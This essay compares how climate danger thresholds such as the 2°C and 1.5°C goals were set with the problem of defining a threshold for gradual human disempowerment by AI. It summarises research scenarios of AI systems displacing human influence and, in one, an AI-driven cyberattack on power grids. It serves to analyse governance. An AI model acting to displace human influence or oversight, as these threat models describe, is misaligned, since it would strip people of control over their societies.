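# Climate danger thresholds and tipping points as precedents for slow-onset AI catastrophe

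## What is being compared, and what is a danger threshold for?

A danger threshold is a line past which people declare a gradual change unacceptable. The best-known examples concern global warming. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to aim to hold the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. These figures mark the warming that governments agreed to call too much, though harm starts below them and increases as temperatures rise.

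Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now describe a harm that would also arrive slowly, which they call gradual disempowerment. It is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Human influence here means people's ability, individually or together, to change what large social systems do. No treaty sets a threshold for its loss. Climate governance has spent more than thirty years setting thresholds for a slow change, with mixed results, so it is the obvious place to look for a method.

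Scientists usually take the average temperature of 1850–1900 as the pre-industrial level, since usable thermometer records from much of the world begin around then. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty, aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by people), but it doesn't define "dangerous". Jaeger and Jaeger point out in *Three views of two degrees* (2010) that this objective is still binding international law, unlike the 2009 declarations in which groups of governments endorsed 2°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses the published science for governments and does not set targets. The Paris Agreement, concluded under the convention in 2015, was the first treaty to include temperature goals.

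### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes its case in six steps. The first is that economies, states and cultures today broadly produce what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. The second is that people keep them that way both explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them tolerably content, whatever is in its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may well matter more than the explicit kind, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen these systems run without it.

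The third step is that people's hold on the systems weakens as the systems come to need them less. Fourth, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen the others. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence policy in ways that make it wealthier. The sixth step concludes that if the systems all drift away from what people want, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the worst case unable to feed and protect themselves.

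Delegation drives the process. It means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person or human institution used to handle. Each act of delegation can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival.

The evidence for the six steps is uneven. Kulveit and colleagues give figures for the current economy, putting labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century and consumer spending at around 70% of output. The nearest thing to a test of the third step is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income and so needs its citizens' taxes less. Such states tend to be more independent of their citizens, as the argument predicts, but they still employ human officials and soldiers, so they show at most a partial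 loosening of the state's dependence on people. The later steps are projections, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how fast the drift would go or how likely it is to run to the end.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the first, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They might live well on capital income or state payments as labour's share of output falls towards zero and machines make most decisions about what the economy produces. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. The cultural parallel is with Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose arts are flourishing with the help of modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states.

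In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means of a decent life as well. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy is rich by standard measures. Citizens could be subject to rules too complex for any of them to follow, in a state that treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk.

People would notice absolute disempowerment because they would be hungry and afraid. They might not notice relative disempowerment at all, because most of the numbers that governments watch would be improving, with higher output, less crime and quicker public services. Kulveit and colleagues still count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Anyone who waits for visible suffering before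 calling the situation dangerous would therefore miss relative disempowerment.

On their account, the loss need not happen on a particular day. It could come about without any single transformative advance in AI or any deliberate act by an AI system, as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. It becomes a catastrophe when people can no longer reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual preprint (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), defines permanent disempowerment as requiring the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The definition brings no new evidence, but it is useful because it locates the danger at the point where the loss becomes irreversible,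 which could come well before or well after anyone feels powerless.

### Accumulation with and without a trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had drawn a related contrast a year earlier in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the conventional picture, in which a very capable AI system causes extinction or permanent ruin in one abrupt event, decisive. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes catastrophe in its usual sense of "a single decisive event". Her alternative is an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

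She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor but the sum may change the climate irreversibly, and with the build-up of nuclear weapons. Greenhouse gases do their damage as they accumulate, without any further event, whereas a nuclear stockpile does most of its damage only if somebody starts a war. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis involves a trigger, so it resembles the stockpile more closely, while gradual disempowerment resembles the greenhouse gases.

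Kasirzadeh's worked scenario shows the difference. By 2040, manipulation by AI assistants, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and the erosion of rights have been weakening institutions for years. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts lead to market crashes, the crashes lead to riots, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh calls the attack "the tipping point", and it has an identifiable date. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no blackouts at all. Social systems keep working, and may work very well, but they stop depending on people or answering to them.

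Later writers have not always kept collapse and disempowerment apart. A taxonomy of AI risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that lasts until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". But its own model of the pathway runs from capable AI through displaced labour to lost autonomy, and includes no critical event. The distinction matters because the two dangers need different thresholds. A threshold for collapse should be based on resilience, and set short of the point where an ordinary shock would bring the system down. Since a society could be robust against cyberattacks and still have handed over most of its decisions, a threshold for disempowerment should instead be based on people's influence, or their ability to win it back.

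In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences (2026) objects that both accounts count only the feedbacks that make matters worse and omit those that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios unfold, but it is less fair to the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressure on each system spreads to the systems people would use to resist it. Jedlička's historical parallels, which he offers mainly as heuristics, cannot show that resistance would come in time, but they do make it a mistake to treat the slide as automatic. A danger threshold would itself be one of the braking mechanisms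 he finds missing, because people would use it to settle in advance what they will object to.

### Found, chosen and agreed lines

The word "threshold" has several meanings, which has caused confusion among conservation biologists. To clear this up, Martin, Runge and colleagues (2009) distinguished three kinds of threshold in *Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds*.

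An ecological threshold is a value at which a small change in the state of a system produces a large change in how the system behaves, as when a modest shift in rainfall turns desert grassland into shrubland. A utility threshold is a value at which a small change makes a large difference to how good people judge the outcome to be, so unlike an ecological threshold, it depends on what people want. A decision threshold is a value at which managers should change what they are doing, and it follows from the other two thresholds and the actions available.

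Their example is a wetland that can hold 2,000 units of water. Farmers want the water for irrigation, and a species of special interest needs it to survive. The people concerned decide that the species should occupy at least 30% of the suitable patches, perhaps because it did so historically. That figure is the utility threshold, and no study of the wetland could have produced it. A model, which includes any ecological threshold, then predicts how the water level affects the chance that a patch loses or gains the species. For each combination of water level and occupied patches, the managers compute how much water to release to get the best current and expected future return. The decision threshold is the point at which the best choice changes, for instance from no irrigation to some.

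Managers often skip this work and use one number both to define a bad outcome and to decide when to act. They regard a shrinking population as bad, so they test for a decline and act once the statistics confirm one. Martin and colleagues note that preventing a decline typically requires acting well before there is any decline to detect. This applies strongly to human influence, because the people who would have to act when the threshold is reached are the ones losing their ability to act.

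A threshold can be a line that people find in a system, one that they choose by judgement, or one at which they have agreed to act. Climate policy has many of the first two kinds. An ice sheet may have a temperature past which its melting sustains itself, and researchers try to find it. The 2°C limit was chosen, although people often talk about it as a discovery. Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three readings of the limit: the edge of catastrophe, the best balance of costs and benefits, and a focal point, which is a solution that many parties can settle on because each expects the others to do the same. They defend the focal-point reading. Climate policy has fewer agreed triggers, and the Paris Agreement contains no measure that takes effect when warming passes 1.5°C. Such triggers are more familiar in AI, where some developers have published capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which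 they promise added safeguards or a halt.

Each kind of line is best suited to a different use. A line found in the system serves as a warning that change past that point may continue by itself. A chosen line helps with coordination, since parties who disagree about exactly how bad things are can still work towards the same number. An agreed trigger makes accountability possible, because the parties have settled beforehand who will do what at which reading, and an outsider can check whether they did. A chosen limit alone doesn't provide this accountability, because everyone can see that the world missed it but no particular party has broken a promise.

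These uses overlap in practice, because a danger in the climate system can help countries coordinate as well as serve as a warning. Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020) modelled climate negotiations in which a catastrophe might strike at a certain temperature. They found that such a threshold could produce large and stable coalitions, most readily when it lay between 2.5 and 3°C. These are model results, and the countries respond to a threshold that the modellers built in.

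Kasirzadeh uses "threshold" in all three ways. When she describes social systems as complex networks, her thresholds are found, like the pressure at which a glass shatters. When she turns to governance, she wants oversight bodies that notice when accumulated disruptions near a critical level, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, which is close to a trigger. In a footnote, she lists four inputs for setting the level: an assessment of likelihood and impact, precedents and trends in AI development, the consensus of a diverse group of experts, and regular updating as society changes. This is a reasonable method for choosing a line, but she leaves the threshold's value to other work. The method also doesn't specify which quantity to measure. Climate negotiators could use temperature, but human influence so far has only proposed indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate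 decisions made primarily by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also leave the question open. Their research priorities include finding out which "thresholds or tipping points" exist in these systems, past which human influence becomes "critically compromised". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists this as an open question. It also calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly, which is lacking even for military systems alone. A speculative preprint, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutions could no longer rebuild lost human capacity, but leaves its location as a research question.

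More data would not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues' question, because it depends partly on a value judgement. "Tipping points" suggests something to discover, but "critically compromised" implies a view about how much influence people ought to have, and over what. Researchers might one day establish that past a certain degree of delegation, voters stop affecting policy in some field. People would still have to decide whether losing influence in that field mattered. The negotiators of the 1992 climate convention had the same problem with the word "dangerous", and they agreed on the treaty without resolving it.

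## How did “dangerous” climate change become a legal standard?

Article 2 of the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) sets the objective of stabilising the amount of greenhouse gas in the air at a level low enough to avoid dangerous interference. It also requires that this happen within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, does not threaten food production, and allows economic development to continue sustainably.

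Neither sentence of Article 2 contains a number. The negotiators chose the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air as the quantity to limit, but they did not set the limit. Oppenheimer and Petsonk (2005), in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the clause, see some advantages in regulating concentration rather than global temperature, because concentration fluctuates less around its trend and rises before the warming it causes. They read the second sentence as a call to slow climate change as well as to limit its size.

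### Where the wording came from

A 1977 report by the US National Research Council already contained two different ideas of a limit, a threshold to stay below and a level that strikes the best balance. The meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell asked whether people could establish which scenarios would have "unacceptable" consequences, while Philip Abelson asked in the foreword what level of carbon dioxide would produce an "optimum" climate.

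At a conference in Toronto in 1988, delegates called for industrial countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, a target based on what seemed politically and economically feasible. An international advisory group of experts instead based its target on the damage warming could cause. The group considered how fast forests and coastlines could adjust, and proposed that warming should not exceed 0.1°C per decade. Its work impressed the Dutch government, which proposed keeping climate change within "tolerable limits". Most negotiators at a 1989 ministerial conference in Noordwijk accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer. The resulting declaration contains early versions of all three conditions in Article 2.

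The phrase about dangerous interference appeared a year later, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Oppenheimer and Petsonk credit the Austrian delegation, which had taken part in the ozone talks. The ozone treaties had no measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere that could constrain later bargaining over interim cuts, and the Austrians wanted the climate treaty to have one. They could also move faster than the Dutch, who had to coordinate with their European partners. In 1991 Austria proposed that the treaty aim to minimise risks to ecosystems, which on its face was stricter than preventing danger. The final text combined elements of the Noordwijk and Geneva declarations.

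The negotiators never settled whether danger was partly a matter of cost, and their text can be read either way. A former US negotiator told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that those who wanted a purely economic definition had lost, because the binding text left out any calculation of what adaptation would cost. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky thought the text favored neither preventing climate change nor adapting to it, so a change people could adapt to might count as harmless.

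### Why scientists would not define danger

The IPCC left it to policy-makers to supply the missing number. Its 2001 report described decisions about dangerous interference as "value judgments determined through socio-political processes", which science could inform. It added that the basis for these decisions would vary between regions because the impacts and people's capacity to cope with them vary. In 2007 the IPCC said that scientists assess which impacts would follow from different amounts of climate change, while policy-makers judge which of those impacts are significant enough to count as dangerous. The Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member governments, is ultimately responsible for interpreting Article 2.

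Oppenheimer and Petsonk's comparison of an ice sheet with coral reefs shows why evidence alone could not settle what counted as dangerous. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet might be the greatest danger in the long run, but when they wrote, estimates of the local warming needed to cause it ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C, and estimates of when it might begin ranged from a century to millennia. Coral reefs were already bleaching, but the economic losses would fall mainly on tourism and fishing in particular places, perhaps too narrowly for governments to agree to define danger by the loss of reefs. Even a government with perfect knowledge of both would have to decide whether a distant catastrophe or a present, local loss should set the limit. Oppenheimer and Petsonk found that the examples in the literature suggested limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C.

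### How evidence becomes a colour

The IPCC declined to define danger but organised the evidence about it. In a chapter of its 2001 Third Assessment Report, Smith and colleagues grouped climate risks into five "reasons for concern": harm to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, total impacts worldwide, and large-scale events such as the loss of an ice sheet. They drew each as a bar that changes colour as global temperature rises, and the diagram became known as the "burning embers".

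*Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) “burning embers”* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works today. Experts review the published evidence on a risk, and each estimates the temperatures at which that risk begins and finishes moving from one level to the next. They share, discuss and revise their estimates over several rounds, then state how confident they are in each transition. In the diagram, the colours blend between the two temperatures. The 2001 diagram was made with a less formal version of this method, based on the literature and its authors' own judgement.

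The current scale has four colours, which Marbaix and colleagues define as follows:

| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Nobody can detect an impact and attribute it to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Scientists can do both, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts are very likely, with lasting or irreversible effects and little ability to adapt |

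For large-scale events, the IPCC's latest assessment, published in 2022, combined evidence on ice sheets, the Amazon forest and coral reefs. According to *Reasons for concern*, a guide from Britain's Met Office, the experts put the change from white to yellow between 0.7 and 1°C of warming, with high confidence, and the change to red between 1.5 and 2.5°C, with medium confidence. They put the change to purple between 2.5 and 4°C, with low confidence because sea-level projections are uncertain at greater warming.

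The change to yellow depends mostly on observation, but the change to red depends on what counts as severe. The IPCC's *Chapter 16*, part of the same assessment, sets benchmarks for this. It calls a rise in deaths severe if it is sustained and exceeds about 2 to 4 per 10,000 people a year. For comparison, road accidents kill about 1.6 per 10,000 a year, and COVID-19 was killing people at an annual rate of about 4 per 10,000 when the chapter was written. For the world economy, severe means annual losses at least as large as those in the worst recessions on record. These benchmarks are sensible, and readers can see and dispute them, but they are still value judgements made by scientists. *Threshold, budget and deadline*, a critique of climate targets, accepts that the IPCC never explicitly prescribed a threshold but argues that the embers helped to create the idea that there was one.

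The risk levels shown in the diagram have also changed. The IPCC's 2007 report revised them only in words, and Smith and colleagues published an updated diagram separately in 2009. *Burning embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) compared successive versions and found that the assessed risk at a given temperature had generally increased. Between the 2014 and 2022 reports, new evidence moved several of the transitions between risk levels by roughly 1°C. By 2022, all five categories reached high risk at around 2°C (C2ES, *The IPCC's Latest*, 2022). If negotiators had written the 2001 diagram into law, they would probably have set the limit too high, which is a point in favour of an objective without a number.

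In *Probabilistic integrated assessment of "dangerous" climate change* (2004), Mastrandrea and Schneider took the temperature at which each of the five bars turned red and counted each temperature passed as adding a fifth to the probability that warming was dangerous. They then combined this scale with a simple model of the climate and the economy and varied the model's uncertain inputs. Under mid-range assumptions, the chance of dangerous interference was about 45% with minimal controls on emissions and close to zero with the model's optimal policy. A policy-maker can use this result without knowing exactly where danger begins. However, it still depends on treating red as dangerous and giving the five bars equal weight, and somebody has to decide what probability is acceptable.

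All of these methods leave the definition to experts. In *Defining and experiencing dangerous climate change* (2004), Dessai, Adger and colleagues contrasted such external definitions with internal ones, which are based on how people perceive and experience danger. A family that has lost its home to a flood may already consider the climate dangerous, whatever the global average temperature. Oppenheimer and Petsonk found that the making of Article 2 had involved almost no ethical and cultural considerations, which they thought an adequate definition would need.

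### A comparable standard for human influence

A clause for AI on the same pattern might read:

> The objective is to keep delegation to AI systems at a level that prevents dangerous interference with human influence. Delegation should proceed at a pace that lets people reverse major delegations, citizens change what their governments do, and the benefits of AI spread.

The condition on reversal is the easiest to test. If a welfare agency has handed its decisions on claims to an AI system, inspectors could ask the agency to process a sample of claims with human staff for a month. If the agency no longer has trained staff, or if nobody can follow the records, its legal right to switch the system off is of little use. But the word "major" would be as open to dispute as "dangerous" has been. Testing agencies and firms one at a time would also miss cases where each could reverse its delegation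 alone but they could not all do so together, for instance because too few trained people remained to staff them all.

Inspectors would find it harder to establish whether citizens can still change what their governments do, because holding elections would not prove it. They would need evidence that changes in what voters want still lead to changes in what the government does.

The condition on benefits is there because some governments would probably insist on it, as some did at Noordwijk, but it would also give them the easiest excuse. By analogy with Bodansky's reading of Article 2, a government could call the change harmless if people had adapted comfortably to having little influence. That would allow relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. Oppenheimer and Petsonk mention a precedent for handling this conflict, the US Clean Air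 Act, under which the regulator sets limits for common pollutants on health grounds and considers cost only when deciding how to meet them. A drafter could likewise leave the benefits of AI out of the definition of danger and consider them when choosing how to comply.

It is less clear who should judge whether the conditions hold. Under the climate convention, governments do, with advice from scientists. Governments are poor judges of an AI standard, since a state that needs its citizens less may gain from the change it is supposed to report. Developers know most about their systems but earn money from delegation. The people affected have the best claim to judge, and their experience would itself be evidence, but some might not mind what they have lost or might be unaware of it.

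The IPCC's division of labour offers a partial answer. An independent panel could estimate how long it would take to reverse a given delegation, what that would cost, and whether anyone still had the skills to do it. Elected legislatures or randomly selected citizens' assemblies could make the value judgement of whether the delegation matters enough to count as major. Citizens would also need a right to bring a complaint, so that a government could not avoid the question. This arrangement would work only while legislatures and courts still had independent influence, so they would have to make the first judgements early.

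### Agreement first, numbers later

Leaving out the number made agreement easier. Governments went from the Geneva declaration to a finished treaty in about eighteen months, and the IPCC (2007) counted 189 ratifications by the end of 2006. The objective also had some practical effect. When the parties reviewed their progress in the mid-1990s, they concluded that the convention's voluntary aim of returning industrial countries' emissions to 1990 levels could not achieve the objective. That conclusion provided the legal basis for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, in which industrial countries accepted binding limits averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The negotiators based those limits mainly on what was feasible, though the idea of avoiding danger had some influence.

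As a result, there was no operative limit for many years. Diplomats lost interest in Article 2 after Kyoto. In the early 2000s, developing countries objected to any discussion that might lead to caps on their emissions, and the United States joined them in calling such talks "premature". Governments did not endorse a global figure until the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, seventeen years after the convention. They attributed its 2°C limit to a "scientific view", but IDDRI, a French policy institute, notes that scientists had never explicitly stated such a view. Tipping points did not appear in the main decision of a UN climate conference until 2022, although Global Tipping Points (2023), an international scientific assessment, considers them exactly the kind of danger Article 2 was meant to prevent.

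The lack of a numerical limit probably doesn't explain all of the delay. In 1992 the United States would not accept even the goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels as binding, so demanding a numerical limit on danger might have produced no treaty. But the convention also set no deadline for the parties to define "dangerous", which was a separate choice. Oppenheimer and Petsonk warned that delay is risky when a problem is cumulative, because some ways of avoiding the danger disappear in the meantime.

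An AI clause would carry the same risk and start from a weaker position, because delegation to AI has no agreed unit, while the 1992 negotiators had a quantity that scientists could already measure. Governments could still adopt the clause first, provided it came with a deadline for naming the delegations they considered major and a schedule for testing whether people could reverse them. They could list these delegations, such as criminal sentencing or the command of weapons, before anyone had worked out how to measure human influence as a whole.

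## Where did 2°C and 1.5°C come from?

The 1992 convention set no temperature limit, but one had been in print since the 1970s. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, the American economist William Nordhaus (1975) suggested, as a first approximation, keeping the effects of carbon dioxide within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. He thought that range was about 5°C in either direction and that the present climate was near the warm end, so another 2 or 3°C would take the world outside anything it had seen for several hundred thousand years. A 1977 version of the paper added a graph that showed the limit at 2°C.

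Jaeger and Jaeger, who traced this history, found that Nordhaus had given no data or references for the claim. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". A decade later, an Antarctic ice core supported his guess about past temperatures, but staying within the natural range doesn't guarantee a tolerable climate, because that range includes an ice-covered Europe and changes in sea level of more than 100 metres. Nordhaus moved on to weighing costs against benefits, and by 2008 his preferred path allowed about 3.5°C of warming by around 2200. In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten his part in the 2°C target.

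### How 2°C became a policy

The international advisory group that wanted to hold warming to 0.1°C per decade also proposed limits on total warming. In a 1990 report published by the Stockholm Environment Institute, the group considered 1°C the safest limit but probably out of reach. It treated 2°C as an upper limit, past which it expected the risks of "grave damage to ecosystems" and of disproportionate responses to grow rapidly. Nordhaus had arrived at 2°C by a different argument, drawing the line at the edge of past experience.

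The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) used both arguments in 1995. It started with a range of global average temperatures, from the coldest of the last ice age, about 10.4°C, to the warmest of the last period between ice ages, about 16.1°C. It expected dramatic changes in ecosystems outside that range. It then allowed an extra 0.5°C at each end, which raised the tolerable maximum to 16.6°C. The global average at the time was about 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. Adding the 0.7°C of warming that had already occurred since pre-industrial times gives 2°C.

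Without the extra half-degree, the same calculation gives 1.5°C, and with a full degree it gives 2.5°C. The two extremes were estimates of past climate, which better evidence could correct, but the margin was a judgement about how far beyond past experience people could safely go.

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the physicist behind this reasoning, also persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. In June 1996 she and the other EU environment ministers declared that global average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level". According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, they were the first political body to back the limit formally. The ministers concluded that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions (DeSmog, 2022). Researchers once thought that concentration was roughly equivalent to 2°C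 of warming, but later studies found that it would probably cause considerably more. The temperature limit did not have to change after this correction, but a limit stated only as a concentration would have allowed more warming than intended.

In 2005 the EU added an economic defence of the 2°C limit, claiming that its benefits outweighed its costs. It cited estimates that 2.5°C of warming could cost 1.5 to 2% of world output and that cutting emissions would slow growth by about 0.003% a year. Jaeger and Jaeger calculated from these figures that tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would avoid damage worth about 0.5% of output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. By the same calculation, it would pay to tighten the limit further, to 1°C or even 0.5°C. Other assumptions about how to value future losses would change the answer again, so the EU's figures did little to support the limit it had already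 chosen.

### The campaign for 1.5°C

By the Copenhagen conference in 2009, the G8 group of large economies had endorsed 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord repeated that limit, but the conference only took note of the Accord. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group with 44 members and observers, wanted a lower limit and campaigned from 2009 under the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive" (Climate Analytics, 2018). More than a hundred countries eventually supported 1.5°C, many of them poor and already suffering from climate change.

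The small islands based their case for 1.5°C on what they could survive. *Why 1.5C matters*, an essay written from their side, argues from safety and never from feasibility. It says that 2°C would be devastating for small islands, while 1.5°C gave at least some of them a hope of keeping most of their land. It also says that vulnerable countries were suffering severe effects at just over 1°C, so even 1.5°C would not be harmless.

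At Cancún in 2010, governments formally adopted the goal of staying below 2°C and agreed to review it periodically and consider strengthening it to 1.5°C. E-International Relations says AOSIS members helped secure the review, with Grenada playing a leading role. The review gave the island states a formal opportunity to ask again for the 1.5°C goal, which they had failed to get adopted.

The first review ran from 2013 to 2015 and included a Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings where government delegates questioned IPCC authors and other experts. Delegates asked what would differ between 1.5 and 2°C. The experts could give only a partial answer, because few studies had examined 1.5°C and the IPCC's latest assessment had mostly compared emission scenarios rather than half-degree steps. The best evidence concerned ecosystems. Delegates heard, for example, that saving at least half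 of the world's coral reefs would require keeping warming below 1.5°C.

The dialogue's final report rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which warming is safe. It recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and said that less warming would be preferable. The report did not establish that 1.5°C was safe, but it gave the islands an official document to cite, and AOSIS cited it before the Paris conference in *A 1.5 degree limit must be a part of the Paris agreement*. Benjamin and Thomas (2016), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, attribute the appearance of 1.5°C in the treaty mainly to the dialogue, after a long struggle led by AOSIS.

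At the Paris talks, small island states asked for "well below 1.5 degrees", according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. The Economist's *The world is going to miss the totemic 1.5°C climate target* reports that all the large countries were inclined against 1.5°C, and the final text was a compromise. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets a goal of "well below" 2°C and mentions only "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Article 2 adds that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change, which is a weaker claim than saying it would prevent danger.

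Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) treats the agreement's wording as a single goal with two possible interpretations. In the first, warming should never exceed 1.5°C. In the second, it may do so temporarily, as long as it always stays well below 2°C and then comes back down. Countries that doubted 1.5°C was achievable could therefore sign the same text as countries that considered it necessary for their survival.

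### The evidence that came afterwards

At Paris, governments also asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in 2018, projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Of the insects in a sample of 105,000 species, 6% would lose more than half of their climatically suitable range at 1.5°C, compared with 18% at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, which would expose up to 10 million fewer people to the related risks, assuming 2010 populations and no adaptation.

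These differences are substantial, but they don't make 1.5°C safe. The coral estimate was bleaker than the one delegates had heard during the expert dialogue, which suggested that half of the reefs could still be saved. The difference in sea level by 2100 is also modest, given that the campaign was about the survival of islands, but 2100 is an early date for the comparison because the sea will keep rising for centuries.

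Much of this evidence did not exist when governments chose the number. *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) gave examples of discernible differences between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, but it came out after the conference. Cointe and Guillemot (2023) conclude in *A history of the 1.5°C target* that the target began as a political initiative within the negotiations and that the IPCC endorsed it later, through the special report. They describe climate science and climate politics as dependent on each other.

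The special report came after governments had adopted the 1.5°C target, but it still tested whether the lower target was worth having, since it could have found that half a degree made little difference. It could not show that 1.5°C was special, because governments had specified the two levels to compare. A comparison of 1.3°C with 1.8°C would probably also have favoured the lower level.

### Finding, choice or meeting place

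Some scientists do think the evidence points to the Paris numbers. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) defend the goal in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, partly because ice sheets and other large parts of the Earth system may tip within a certain range of warming. In *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development*, a press release about the paper, Winkelmann says that "half a degree really matters". This supports keeping warming low in the range, but a range of possible danger does not determine a specific limit. Schellnhuber himself has described 2°C as clearly a political goal and no magical limit.

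At the other extreme, the political scientist Roger Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the number in the Paris Agreement to the German council's 1995 statement and asks why governments should prefer it to 1, 2.5 or 3°C. He has a point about the exact figure, because the council's calculation included a half-degree margin. But "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the range, because the same evidence could not have supported a target of 0.2 or 8°C.

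In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, written just before the Paris conference, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues take a position between these two. They call 2°C a political decision informed by science, and a compromise between what policy-makers considered tolerable and what they thought achievable. No scientific assessment had defended or recommended it. The researchers found little evidence of a single global threshold, although many kinds of harm grow faster than the temperature does. Very hot days, for instance, are about six times as common at 1°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and more than twenty times as common at 2°C. This is a good reason to stop warming early, but it doesn't identify a particular temperature as the limit.

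The IPCC has been careful not to mark a danger threshold. When governments met in Yokohama in March 2014 to approve the summary of an IPCC report, the draft "burning embers" diagram had dotted lines at 2 and 4°C. St Lucia and several other countries asked for another at 1.5°C. Others objected that this would amount to prescribing a policy. The delegates rejected a compromise with lines at every half-degree and approved the diagram with no lines.

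Jaeger and Jaeger accept that 2°C is not a discovery, but argue that it can still help people coordinate. If a dozen strangers had to find one another in Paris on Sunday at noon without having agreed on a place, many would go to the Eiffel Tower, because each would expect the others to think of it. The tower doesn't have to be the best meeting place. Similarly, many European towns have a speed limit of 50 km/h, although no study could show that 50 is right and 47 or 53 wrong. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and one of 100 would make it too dangerous, but between those extremes it matters more to have one limit than to have the perfect one.

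This best explains how 2°C outlasted so many different justifications. Jaeger and Jaeger wrote that policy-makers treated the number as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political matter. Their account explains the rise of 1.5°C less well. They thought 2 was a much better focal point than 1.5, yet within five years 1.5°C was in a treaty, and it later became the better-known goal. Being round and familiar had helped 2°C, but 1.5°C became prominent because countries campaigned for it.

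### The case for dropping 2°C

In October 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that governments should abandon the 2°C goal. They said it had become unachievable because so little had been done. Victor told *National Geographic* that keeping it "forces us to continue to pretend that it's feasible". They also argued that average surface temperature is a poor measure of what people are doing to the climate. It had risen only slowly since the late 1990s, while the oceans kept taking up heat.

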